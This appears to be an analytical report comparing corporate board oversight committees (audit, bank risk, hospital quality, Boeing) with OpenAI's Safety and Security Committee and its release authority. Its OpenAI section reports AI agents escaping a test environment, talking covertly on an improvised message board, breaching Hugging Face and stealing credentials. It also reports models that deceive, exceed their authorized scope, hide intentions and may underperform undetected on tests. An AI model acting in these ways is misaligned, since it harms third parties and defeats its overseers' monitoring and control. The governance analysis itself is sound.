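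**Internal audit.** One person in Gendron's interviews called the internal and external auditors the committee's "eyes and ears". The directors in Cohen and colleagues' 2013 study thought the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had substantially raised internal auditors' status. But the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Interacting with Audit Committees* (2015) found that in some regions internal auditors had little opportunity to meet the committee without management present. More recently, Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues interviewed 29 heads of internal audit at US public companies and found that their evaluations of corporate governance were often piecemeal. The interviewees could describe much better methods than their companies used, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

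In Tapestry Networks' *Effective audit committee leadership* (2020), chairs say they consult management, other directors and the external auditor well before each meeting, and coach executives on their presentations. The chair learns a lot this way, but the other members may have less to notice because the chair has already helped management tidy up the material.

**The agenda.** Members in Tapestry Networks' *Effective AC leadership* (2022) draw up the year's calendar with management and leave room for new issues. This seems reasonable, though managers can use the agenda to protect themselves, as Spira's finance director shows. A contentious item placed last may get five minutes. The chairs in the 2020 discussion tried to prevent this by budgeting time for each item and holding separate sessions on difficult subjects. A safety committee would also need the power to call meetings at short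 notice, because model releases don't follow an annual calendar.

New committee members need time to learn the role. One chair in Tapestry Networks' *Staying ahead of the curve* (2026) spent a year preparing a successor, who sat in on all the pre-meeting talks. Another praised a full-day course run by the company's auditor. The course was probably useful, but its lessons on planning the agenda came from a firm that the committee oversees.

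Committee members also need good briefing papers and enough time to read them. In a 2009 survey summarized by NC State's ERM Initiative, audit committee members felt least effective at overseeing technology risk, fraud risk, the company's other significant risks and the financial crisis. They also rated the information they received on those subjects as poor. It is hard to question a risk that the papers barely describe, though the members may have been blaming the papers for their own difficulties.

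Brennan and Kirwan cite an argument that small changes, such as sending directors their papers well before the meeting, can matter a lot. Audit committees know months ahead when the accounts will arrive, but a safety committee may get the last test results for a new model only a few days before the planned launch. Even with full access to the results, it could run out of time to read them.

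## Board committees for risk and safety in banks, hospitals and aircraft manufacturing

Audit committees guard against misleading accounts, which mostly cost people money. Some other board committees exist to prevent harms closer to those an AI model could cause, such as a banking crisis, a patient's death or a plane crash. Researchers have studied these committees much less than audit committees, and for aircraft manufacturing the evidence comes from one company, Boeing.

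Like AI safety committees, bank risk committees also have no common standards for measuring risk. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with accounting, which does have common standards. One committee chair told the researchers that a risk committee looks through the windshield for hazards, while the audit committee looks in the rearview mirror.

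### Strong risk officers and bank losses

A bank's chief risk officer tracks risk across all of its businesses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined whether banks with powerful chief risk officers and active risk committees had smaller extreme losses. The August 2012 version of the paper, used here, covers 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The paper appeared in a journal in 2013.

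Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of each bank's risk management from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

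Four of the index's six components describe the risk officer, so it measures an executive's standing more than a committee's. The committees were often weak. In about 69% of observations, no independent committee member had financial industry experience.

The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). The average was 4.7%. When the index was one standard deviation higher, tail risk the following year was about 5% lower in the simplest comparison (a fall of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%) and 13% lower when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time (about 4.1%). Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

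These comparisons also have the selection problem, since a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's own results suggest this. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole result, though they think such changes also matter in practice.

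They also tried to separate the effects of the risk officer and the committee. During the crisis, better committee oversight was associated with lower tail risk and fewer bad loans, while a better-paid risk officer was associated with higher profits. Over the longer period, neither was significantly associated with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. The evidence is therefore stronger for the officer and committee together than for either one separately.

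### Risk committees required by law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had both, so researchers could compare them with the banks that had to change.

Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three co-authors tested whether Dodd-Frank's risk oversight requirement made banks safer, using data from 2005 to 2018 (*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Their analysis included a comparison of banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. They ran 120 tests, using five measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3% of the tests, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the rest. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction,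 so there is no sign that the requirement made banks safer. The 14% is higher than chance would produce, but the tests reuse the same banks, and a few unusual ones could account for many of the results.

Stulz and colleagues also found no reduction in risk at banks that set up a committee after the law. Banks that had set one up earlier had lower tail risk, but also more volatile share prices and lower returns. The benefit was clearest at banks whose early committees had more risk expertise. Where half the members were experts, bad loans tended to be lower by 0.25% of assets than where none were, a large difference given the average of about 0.5%.

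That result warrants some caution. The researchers counted an MBA as risk expertise and looked at eight outcomes. The abstract of Stulz and colleagues' 2021 draft reported only that risk committees do not reduce risk on average, so the contrast between voluntary and required committees became prominent later. The study also treats every committee set up from 2010 onward as required, though some banks would probably have created one anyway.

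### Why the bank studies disagree

The studies measure different things. Congress could require a risk committee and a risk officer, but it did not require banks to make the officer one of their best-paid executives or to choose committee members who would ask hard questions. JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012 (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012).

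The law may also have imposed risk committees on the banks with the least to gain from them. Before it passed, large and complex banks were the most likely to have one. A bank that mostly makes ordinary loans can follow its risks through its accounts, which the audit committee already oversees, so there's little reason to expect much change from requiring it to add a risk committee.

Banks earn money by taking risks, so it is also odd to demand that a bank's risk committee reduce them. A board that trusts its risk measurements may reasonably decide to take more risk. Similarly, an AI company could launch more powerful models because a good safety committee made it confident enough to do so.

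The years after 2010 may also have been too quiet for the benefits to show, since a committee that prevents rare disasters has no visible effect when none threatens. But this can't explain everything, because Stulz and colleagues found no benefit during the crisis either. Of the 61 large banks in their 2006 data, the 24 that had risk committees did no better in 2007 and 2008 than the others, and more expertise on the committee didn't help. This conflicts with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding on committee oversight, but the crisis comparison has only 77 observations, so it deserves little weight.

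Finally, the law gave these committees a lot of routine work. Stulz and colleagues interviewed 19 risk committee chairs in 2017, including 14 at banks, who said their committees spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters. A law meant to make AI safety committees read more test results could add routine work that leaves them less time to do so.

The interviews also suggest that the committees were not ceremonial. Chairs talked to the risk officer without the chief executive present, and none described a chief executive obstructing this. One doubted that a risk officer could stay in the job if the committee's chair began to think the officer was not being fully straightforward. Audit committees often lacked this kind of influence over a key employee. However, the chairs were describing their own work, and they reported few disagreements with management, an average of 1.7 on a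 scale from 1 ("never") to 5. As with audit committees, this could mean that management anticipated the committee's objections or that the committee rarely had any.

### Hospital boards and patient deaths

Hospital boards are responsible for the quality of care as well as the finances, and many have set up a quality committee. Joanna Jiang and her colleagues surveyed hospital chief executives about their boards. The US government summary *Hospital governing boards are actively engaged in quality oversight* compares boards that had a quality committee with boards that did not:

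| Practice | With a committee | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a quality scorecard | 91% | 79% |
| Sets strategic goals for quality | 90% | 68% |
| Helps set the organization's quality agenda | 72% | 53% |
| Helps set the agenda for the board's own discussion of quality | 49% | 33% |
| Requires key groups to align their quality efforts | 43% | 29% |
| Has a written quality policy and communicates it widely | 34% | 26% |

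A second paper, *Board oversight of quality* (Jiang, Lockee and colleagues, 2009), matched survey answers from 445 public and nonprofit hospitals with how often patients received recommended care and with death rates, adjusted for how sick the patients were. Hospitals with a board quality committee performed better, and those whose chief medical officer sat on the committee did better still. Other practices linked to better results included comparing the hospital's figures with national benchmarks and making quality part of senior executives' performance reviews.

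The result for chief medical officers resembles Agrawal and Chadha's weak evidence that companies with a finance chief on the audit committee had fewer restatements. A safety committee could gain some of an insider's knowledge if the company's head of testing attended its meetings without a vote.

These results don't show that quality committees save lives, because hospitals chose whether to have one. Boards with a committee were also more likely to follow every other practice in the table, so the committee may be a sign of a careful hospital. Jiang and colleagues asked about 13 practices and used two kinds of outcome, so one or two significant results could easily be due to chance. The chief executives were also reporting on their own boards.

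Hospitals had no equivalent of the Dodd-Frank requirement for these surveys to study. Given the bank results, requiring every hospital to have a quality committee might not produce the differences seen in the surveys.

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders then sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). According to the complaint, before the crashes the board had no committee directly responsible for airplane safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The audit committee oversaw risk but did not focus on safety.

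Under Delaware's Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) describe the *Boeing* ruling as one of several in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product safety failure. But the court had to accept the complaint's allegations at that stage of the case, and no trial tested them.

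Boeing had formed an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the second crash. The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and reforms that included the committee. Boeing also agreed to have at least three directors who knew about aviation, engineering or product safety, to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair, and to create a safety organization that reports to both the chief engineer and the committee.

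On paper, the committee then met all three conditions from the audit research. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes its members as independent, with extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received regular reports on safety risks, repair work on the production line and employees' safety concerns. Boeing also aimed to tell directors of serious incidents within 24 hours where practicable.

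On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a nearly new 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets, and Boeing workers had removed the bolts to open the plug and reach the rivets. None of the workers on the job that day had experience with door plugs. They didn't put the bolts back, record the removal or have an inspector check the work.

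The committee met within a day and twice more the following week, then joined an inspection of the factory. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, grounded 171 planes and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. In March, after auditing Boeing and Spirit, the FAA alleged 97 failures to comply with its rules. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in 2025 that the missing bolts were a symptom of "systemic nonconformance issues".

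Shareholders sued again, arguing that the directors had ignored dozens of warnings. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026, finding that the board had received extensive reports on manufacturing problems and management's efforts to fix them, and that many of the reports were unrelated to the door plug. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who represented the defendants, emphasize the court's deference to directors. Shareholders had to show bad faith, so a board that did its job badly could still win. The ruling is good evidence that the directors were paying attention, but much weaker evidence that this made the planes safer.

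The committee's papers had covered the right subjects. In June 2023 it learned that repair work had increased by 2.4% since the previous year. It had also seen reports about missing or inaccurate manufacturing records. A month before the blowout, a presentation showed that employees had raised fewer safety concerns in 2023 than in 2022, which could mean there was less to report or people had stopped reporting. A director could not have learned from these summaries that one plane was about to leave the factory without its bolts. A safety committee that sees only a model's summary scores could miss a serious failure in the same way.

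Boeing shows that serious failures can occur on the factory floor even when a company has an independent and expert safety committee that receives regular reports. The case can't show that the committee was useless, because nobody can observe Boeing in the same years without it. The committee may have prevented other accidents. It also started work at a company with old problems, just before Boeing lost many of its experienced workers because of the pandemic. The case also can't show that a safety committee would have prevented the two crashes, although a board that heard regularly about safety would at least have had more chances to ask about the plane.

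### Whether these committees could stop anything

Bank risk committees mostly oversee and advise. The charters that Stulz and colleagues reviewed give them no role in management. The committees review the bank's risk policies and limits, and managers decide which loans and trades to make within those limits. A committee can make a class of trades harder by pressing for a lower limit, but it doesn't approve individual trades.

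Hospital boards have more direct power. *Corporate Responsibility* (2021), a guide for directors of health care organizations, says that hospital boards are traditionally responsible for granting, restricting and revoking doctors' membership of the medical staff. A board can therefore stop a dangerous surgeon from operating. Unless the board delegates this power to its quality committee, the committee can only recommend that the board use it.

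Some hospital boards also require major new clinical programs to meet quality criteria. Jiang and colleagues found that this practice was associated with better care, lower mortality or both. Of the practices in these studies, it is the closest to release authority, because the hospital must meet a standard before offering patients something new. The result has the same selection problem as the other findings, and the study did not measure how often boards turned programs down.

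Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee had a broad duty to oversee the safe design, production and delivery of aircraft. The 2026 ruling describes the reports the committee received and the questions it considered, but no power of its own to stop a delivery. The full board could act, and Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that it had agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety. After the blowout, Boeing paused work at the factory, but the FAA set the production cap and refused to lift it until satisfied with Boeing's improvements. Boeing's managers could not have the cap removed by negotiating with their own directors, whereas an AI company's managers may be able to negotiate an end to a delay that depends on the safety committee alone.

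## What AI companies' own record shows

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has its own written authority to stop a product's release, which Boeing's safety committee lacked. Its chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. The rest of the public record is short and consists mostly of OpenAI's announcements, two agreements with state attorneys general, and a couple of pages of a trial transcript.

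### From advisory panel to release authority

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes and advise the full board. The first directors on the committee were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, joined in June. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of security and safety systems. Counting Altman, six of the ten members worked for the company. The committee knew the company well, but it was reviewing its own members' work and could only make recommendations.

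OpenAI remade the committee that September without Altman or the employees. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major launches, and the committee could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. The committee would also approve OpenAI's criteria for launching models and talk regularly with its safety and security teams. But the update gave the power to delay launches to the committee "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could act if the other directors disagreed.

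OpenAI then set out to make raising money easier by turning its business, which a nonprofit controlled, into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts that the first version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of the plan's critics, points out that this version would have left the nonprofit with philanthropy and no explicit connection to AI safety.

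The attorneys general of California and Delaware could oppose OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan. Under that plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC and keeps the SSC as a committee of its own board.

### What the attorneys general secured

The terms that matter most for the committee come from California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's terms are very similar.

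| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Approval right | A contract gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group PBC's actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models |
| Halting releases | The SSC can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| The chair's seat | The chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's, can attend all PBC board and committee meetings, and gets the information PBC directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on AI safety |
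| Resources | The PBC gives the Foundation the staff, technology and support it reasonably needs, free of charge; if they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides |
| Nonprofit-only directors | Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the SSC's chair serves only on the Foundation's board |
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, PBC directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and not shareholders' profits |

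OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has an unusually strong power: it can halt a release that passes the company's own thresholds. It doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule, whereas an audit committee usually has to argue from accounting standards.

The approval right is harder to assess. California's text describes it as "consistent with current practice", and *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes or paraphrases Kolter as saying that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it. The right could mean that every major launch needs the committee's approval, in which case managers have to bring it enough evidence to get that approval, or only that the committee can stop a launch, in which case it has to notice a problem in time.

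The chair's right to information also has a gap, because it covers only what the PBC's directors receive. If managers keep a report from those directors, the agreement doesn't entitle the chair to see it either. The clause on resources is generous as written, because the Foundation's board wins any dispute, but nearly all the people who would decide for the Foundation also sit on the board of the company that would have to pay.

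Neither agreement sets an independence test for the SSC's other members. The California agreement requires most PBC directors to be independent, but it lets the PBC's board judge which relationships would compromise a director's independence, much as the NYSE let company boards do for audit committee members before 1999.

### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On May 12, 2026, he testified about such delays in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), he said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, the committee's requests for information or data before its final review had ended up delaying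 a model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Although it found fault with much else, the coalition called this encouraging and counts the term on halting releases as met. Kolter had some reason to make his committee look active, but OpenAI's records could easily have proved him wrong, so the basic facts are probably right. He didn't say in his testimony which models were delayed, for how long or over what concerns.

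The attorneys general wrote that the committee can "require" safeguards, while Kolter told both O'Brien and the court that it "requests" delays. The difference may matter, although a request that management always grants has the same effect as an order. Management didn't push back on the two delays, but that could be because they were short or because the models weren't ready anyway.

The delays caused by questions may be better evidence of influence. They suggest that at least some launches wait for the committee's final review, which fits the stronger reading of the approval right. They also show that the committee can slow a launch without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, much as an audit committee can delay a company's accounts by declining to recommend them.

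### Who decided on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had said that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, which it now considered sufficient. The explanation uses "we" throughout and never mentions the SSC. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, also uses "we" when reporting the risk ratings.

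OpenAI's usual procedure suggests that "we" meant the company's management. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of employees judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group then advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision, so management probably decided to release Astra. The SSC may well have reviewed that decision, given what Kolter said about final reviews, but no public source reports that it approved the launch or caused the delay.

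The decision needed a lot of judgment. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's framework dated from April 2025 and did not specify the safeguards a Critical model needs, although OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. The coalition complains that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards. OpenAI announced in August that it would update the framework, and *Path to Astra* describes the new protections in detail.

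The evidence was also mixed. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But Astra was better at hiding its intentions when testers told it to. OpenAI concedes in the system card that it probably could not reliably detect the model secretly underperforming on tests. A director could reasonably approve the launch on this evidence or ask for another month.

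### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

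CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes the delay as OpenAI's choice. There is no public evidence that the SSC made the decision, so it should not be counted as a success for the committee, even though the committee exists to make decisions of this kind.

If management acted alone, the case shows that a company can hold back a model without its board forcing it to. Doing so was probably less of a sacrifice than usual, though, because the new model was an update to GPT-6 Astra, which had been available to customers for less than a month. Management may also have expected the committee to object. The Canadian audit committee members whom Gendron and Bédard interviewed thought their own power worked this way. Outsiders can't tell a company that anticipates its committee's objections from one that has high standards of its own.

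### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Not For Private Gain put together this timeline, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that should have been isolated from one another start using an improvised message board |
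| June 27 | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that stopping it is "not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI's repair also wipes the message board |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations; the agents soon find another way to communicate |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

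About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the evaluations it had given them.

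The only public information about the SSC's role is a statement made after the attack. In late July, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the message board in May, the warning in June or the crash in July. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose this.

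The timeline suggests that managers mostly failed to recognize the problem, rather than hiding it from the directors. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack. The staff who noticed the message board in May did not understand what it meant, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations. The chair's right to receive whatever the PBC's directors receive is little help when nobody in the company has recognized the problem. The June warning is the exception, because someone considered whether to stop and decided against it. A committee that automatically received such decisions might have asked why.

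The incident also happened before any launch. Release authority lets a committee keep a dangerous model from customers, but OpenAI was still testing the models that caused this damage, including one it had no plans to sell. The agreements with the attorneys general also cover model development, so the committee could probably have demanded safer tests if it had known.

OpenAI has answered some of the criticism. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe, and sets out a plan to secure its research systems. The company paused some training for two weeks and delayed certain larger training runs until late August. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now contains models during research, tests and monitors them before launch, and discloses incidents.

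Sources also disagree about whether OpenAI still has the team that would inform the committee. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements, lists the team as dissolved.

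### The committee's members and their ties

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. If nobody else has joined or left the SSC since O'Brien described it, three of its five members serve on both boards.

*OpenAI Report Card* calls this overlap between the boards a structural conflict of interest, which is partly fair. But every audit committee consists of directors of the company it oversees, and few people think that alone disqualifies them. OpenAI's directors also have to ignore shareholders' profits when they decide about safety, and those on both boards must take yearly training on their duties. The more practical difficulty is that the same people may approve a revenue plan and have to delay the product it depends on the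 same day, and a rule about what they may consider can't make them forget the plan.

Business ties are a separate problem. The review draws on documents from the Musk lawsuit to list several:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI.
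- Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* reports that Altman rejected Musk's claims and testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in.

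Of these, D'Angelo's shares matter most for release decisions, because he sits on the SSC. A delayed launch might reduce OpenAI's need for chips, though one model is unlikely to have much effect on a contract of that size. Knowing the size of his stake would help in judging how much this matters. The audit research on members' shareholdings gives some reason for concern, but shares in a supplier are a weaker incentive than shares in the company itself.

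### A committee without its own staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full time on overseeing the PBC. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants but still had no chief executive as of September 2026. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode who helped write the coalition's report, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

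OpenAI seems to think that safety expertise belongs in the company. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research. Taylor said that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", while the Foundation is a grantmaking organization. The coalition objects that this leaves out the Foundation's duty to oversee the PBC, but it may be reading too much into an answer to a question about research.

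An audit committee doesn't have a large staff either, but it can rely on the outside auditor. The SSC can ask for the company's people and technology under the agreement on resources. But an employee on loan goes back to the same managers afterward, and may not want to be known as the person who held up a launch. In 2024 OpenAI said it would consult outside experts to support the committee, including Rob Joyce, a former government cybersecurity official. How much the committee uses such experts today is not public.

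### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano is about as technically qualified as a director could be. He led an AI safety team at OpenAI until early 2021, long enough ago to satisfy even the five-year wait that the Blue Ribbon Committee proposed before former employees could serve on audit committees.

Christiano also doesn't sound like someone who joined to reassure the public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these were rough personal beliefs. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members took the problem.

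*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, notes that it came only weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director, and suggests that it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the choice of person is less so, since a company that only wanted good publicity could have found a safety expert who didn't publish estimates of catastrophe on the day of the announcement.

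Under California's text, a "current" Foundation director will serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano, who was not, would not qualify. Delaware's summary requires only two nonprofit-only directors within a year, and even the critics accept that his appointment met the requirement.

Christiano also has high standing among AI researchers, which Badolato's research suggests an expert needs to restrain managers. He joined six days after Astra's release, so he can't have influenced that decision as a committee member.

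### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment (making models do what people intend). A week later, the three wrote to the SSC and two other advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak up, and that safety depends on staff being able to raise concerns and work with outside experts.

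The letter contains only their side, so it can't establish whether the dismissals were justified. Judging by their rebuttals, the dispute was about leaks, contacts with outsiders and access to an executive's email. They deny leaking a story about new models that would be harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni say they dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove access she no longer needed, and that she reported it within minutes. If OpenAI has evidence that they knowingly broke its rules on confidential information, the dismissals could be justified however good their safety work was.

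Two details are relevant to directors' access to information. Balesni says he discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with board members as well as executives, so at least some directors were in direct contact with safety staff. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organization that investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni worked on the company's inquiry, which the SSC was overseeing. OpenAI therefore dismissed two people who had helped produce evidence for that review.

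The dismissals may have had nothing to do with that evidence, but they could still discourage the next person from reporting bad news, just as dismissing an auditor could. The attorneys general's terms don't mention the hiring or firing of safety staff, and there is no public sign that the SSC was consulted.

The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The last request would burden OpenAI very little. Clear rules would protect employees from arbitrary dismissal and make deserved dismissals easier for OpenAI to defend.

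### The Deployment Safety Board

Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's models ahead of launch. Its members were drawn from the two companies, but it was not a committee of either one's directors. Both companies stood to gain from new products.

In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the panel's approval. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. Testimony in 2026 also described a model that went into use without the panel's review.

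A small test in one country may have done no harm, but it shows that even independent, expert panel members can't object to a launch they haven't heard about. The SSC's contractual approval right may be meant to prevent this. It works only if the people launching a model know that they need approval and don't decide that their case is an exception, most obviously because it's "only a test".

### Who can stop a release at other companies

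Most of OpenAI's competitors leave release decisions to management. They revise their safety policies often, so the dates below matter.

**Anthropic's** Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. This gives the Trust influence over who supervises the chief executive, but no vote on individual models. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for launch, and told the board and the Trust before going ahead. The board could presumably have overruled them, but the policy did not require it to approve each launch. A new version in February 2026 weakened an earlier promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, so directors who want to stop a launch have a weaker written commitment to cite.

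**Google DeepMind**'s Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 sends plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal management panels such as the company's AGI Safety Council. Panel members may know far more about the models than outside directors would, but they work for the company that wants to launch them.

**Meta**'s Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, leaves the decision to senior managers. A board committee might not change much there, because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace any director who refused to give way.

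**SpaceXAI**, formerly xAI, published a risk management framework in August 2025 that made individual employees responsible for particular risks. This makes it clear whom to ask when something goes wrong, but it doesn't give anyone outside management the power to block a release.

A management panel can still stop a launch, as one may have done with GPT-6.1 Astra, and it can act faster than part-time directors. But its members ultimately report to the chief executive, who can overrule them or abolish the panel. Altman can't abolish the SSC on his own, and the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

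## What a safety committee needs before it can delay a launch

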